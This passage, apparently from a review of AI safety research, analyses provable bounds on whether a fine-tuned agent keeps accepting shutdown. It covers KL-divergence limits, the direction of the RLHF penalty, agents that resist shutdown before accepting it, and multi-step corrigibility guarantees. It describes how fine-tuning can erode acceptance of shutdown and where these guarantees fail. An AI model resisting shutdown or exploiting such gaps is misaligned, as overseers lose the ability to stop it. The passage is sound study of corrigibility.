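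*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) illustrates how pessimistic proven bounds can be. For a transformer with 145 million weights, trained to keep its bound low while matching the accuracy of an ordinary model, the proven upper bound was $10^{264}$. This bound covers a whole network and differs from $b$, but if $b$ were anywhere near as large, the theorem would cover no measurable change. A version with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, while the ordinary model predicted 39%.

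Greater capability makes the problem worse, because a capable model may notice differences between test and deployment inputs that people overlook when they try to make the two alike. Its activations in tests and in deployment would then be further apart. In the last example, increasing $r$ from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the possible loss from 0.5% to 50%. Gunter and colleagues point out that developers can measure this distance directly. But developers would need activations from real deployment, and situations that have not yet occurred may produce larger distances.

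### A version based on KL divergence

Gunter and colleagues suggest replacing their measure of size with the KL divergence, which is used in the RLHF penalty. The KL divergence from an old policy to a new one is infinite if the new policy never does something that the old one sometimes did. Keeping it finite therefore ensures that the new policy still sometimes takes every action leading to shutdown that the old one sometimes took.

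The RLHF penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old, and gives no such assurance. If a policy shuts down with probability 0.1 and fine-tuning reduces that to zero, the penalty for that step is only $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the penalty as an average over the states that the new policy visits, so a state where the old policy would have shut down does not affect the penalty if the new policy never reaches it.

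Later papers supply a useful inequality, though for single answers. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, both show that fine-tuning can change the average rate of harmful answers by at most the square root of half the expected KL divergence. Shutting down is also a yes-or-no outcome, and the divergence over a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step. If $\kappa$ is the average divergence per step from the old policy to the new one, over the states that the old agent visits, and $T$ is the old agent's average number of steps, then

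$$P_{\text{safe}}(\text{new})\ \ge\ P_{\text{safe}}(\text{old})-\sqrt{\kappa T/2}.$$

This is a simple KL version of the second theorem, for a changed policy in an unchanged environment. It also holds for changed transition probabilities, so it applies to the agent that shuts down one time in ten.

| Probability diverted per step | True loss of safety | Limit from Theorem 6.5 | Limit from KL divergence |
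|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.22% | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 10% | none | 23% |

The KL limit is looser for tiny changes but tighter for larger ones. It needs neither $b$ nor $\lambda$, and it holds for changes of any size.

Ordinary fine-tuning still changes a model too much for this guarantee to be useful. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned several models on school mathematics and found that most settings produced a divergence of up to 0.3 per token, measured from the new model to the old. At that rate, a 16-token answer has a total divergence of 4.8. A total of $\log 100\approx4.6$ is enough for a model to stop doing something it used to do 99% of the time, so a limit of 4.8 rules out very little.

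Sabbaghi and colleagues do not try to certify the model. They train it to keep its reward under the worst fine-tuning within a KL limit, which leads to the objective

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for an answer and $\lambda$ is now a setting that controls caution. Suppose one model always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training treats them as equally good. With $\lambda=0.5$, the new objective gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.75, because fine-tuning could easily make the second model's rare bad answers common. The method substantially reduced the loss of safety in several models after later fine-tuning.

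Their KL limit applies to the average over all prompts. If 1% of prompts involve shutdown, an average divergence of 0.05 permits a divergence of 5 on those prompts, which is enough to make a model that accepted shutdown 99% of the time stop accepting it. Latif and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their own experiments. They measured KL divergence with a system prompt instructing the model to be safe, so the small values they recorded don't limit how much its behaviour changed without that prompt.

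Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They prove that keeping an advanced agent close in KL divergence to a model that merely predicts a trusted agent's actions does not reliably control the advanced agent. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice.

### Shutting down late

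Both theorems by Gunter and colleagues count an agent as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and then accepts it. The first limits the average delay, but the second has no time limit, so a one-in-a-million chance of accidental shutdown at every step would make any agent perfectly safe by its measure.

Gunter and colleagues suggest that the definition of a safe state could include a deadline, such as shutting down within five minutes. The state must then include a clock, which also improves the bound. If the agent in the example has 20 steps to shut down, it does so 87.8% of the time. It never returns to the same combination of state and time, so $\lambda=0$ and the theorem's factor drops from 110 to 2. Diverting $\eta$ at each of the 20 steps is a change of size $40\eta$, so the theorem limits the loss to $80\eta$ instead of $220\eta$. The true loss is about $8.8\eta$.

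Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves results for a stricter standard called corrigibility. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the off switch, and must not press it itself. Any agents it creates must behave the same way. Nayebi gives the agent separate scores for deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and its task, and weights them so that the task never outweighs the others.

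For a single decision, the probability of a violation is at most

$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\big),$$

where the $\Delta$s are safety margins set by the weights, $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the agent falls short of the best plan, and $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ is the largest error in its learned total score. With margins of 1 and errors of 0.01, this gives 15%. Unlike the theorems by Gunter and colleagues, it covers errors in what the agent has learned to value.

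The extension to many steps is much weaker than it looks because it requires every margin to exceed $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is at least the sum of the first four weights. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of $B$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. Such an agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next step as about the present one. The bound also contains the factor $1+1/\gamma+\dots+1/\gamma^{T-1}$, which exceeds 387 million for ten steps. This factor arises because errors late in a run hardly affect a heavily discounted total, so a nearly optimal plan can include them. Gunter and colleagues avoid this in their first theorem by requiring the policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just at the start.

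Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. Testers can estimate how often an agent violates them within a fixed number of steps by running it repeatedly. If a million runs produce no violation, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million in the situations tested.
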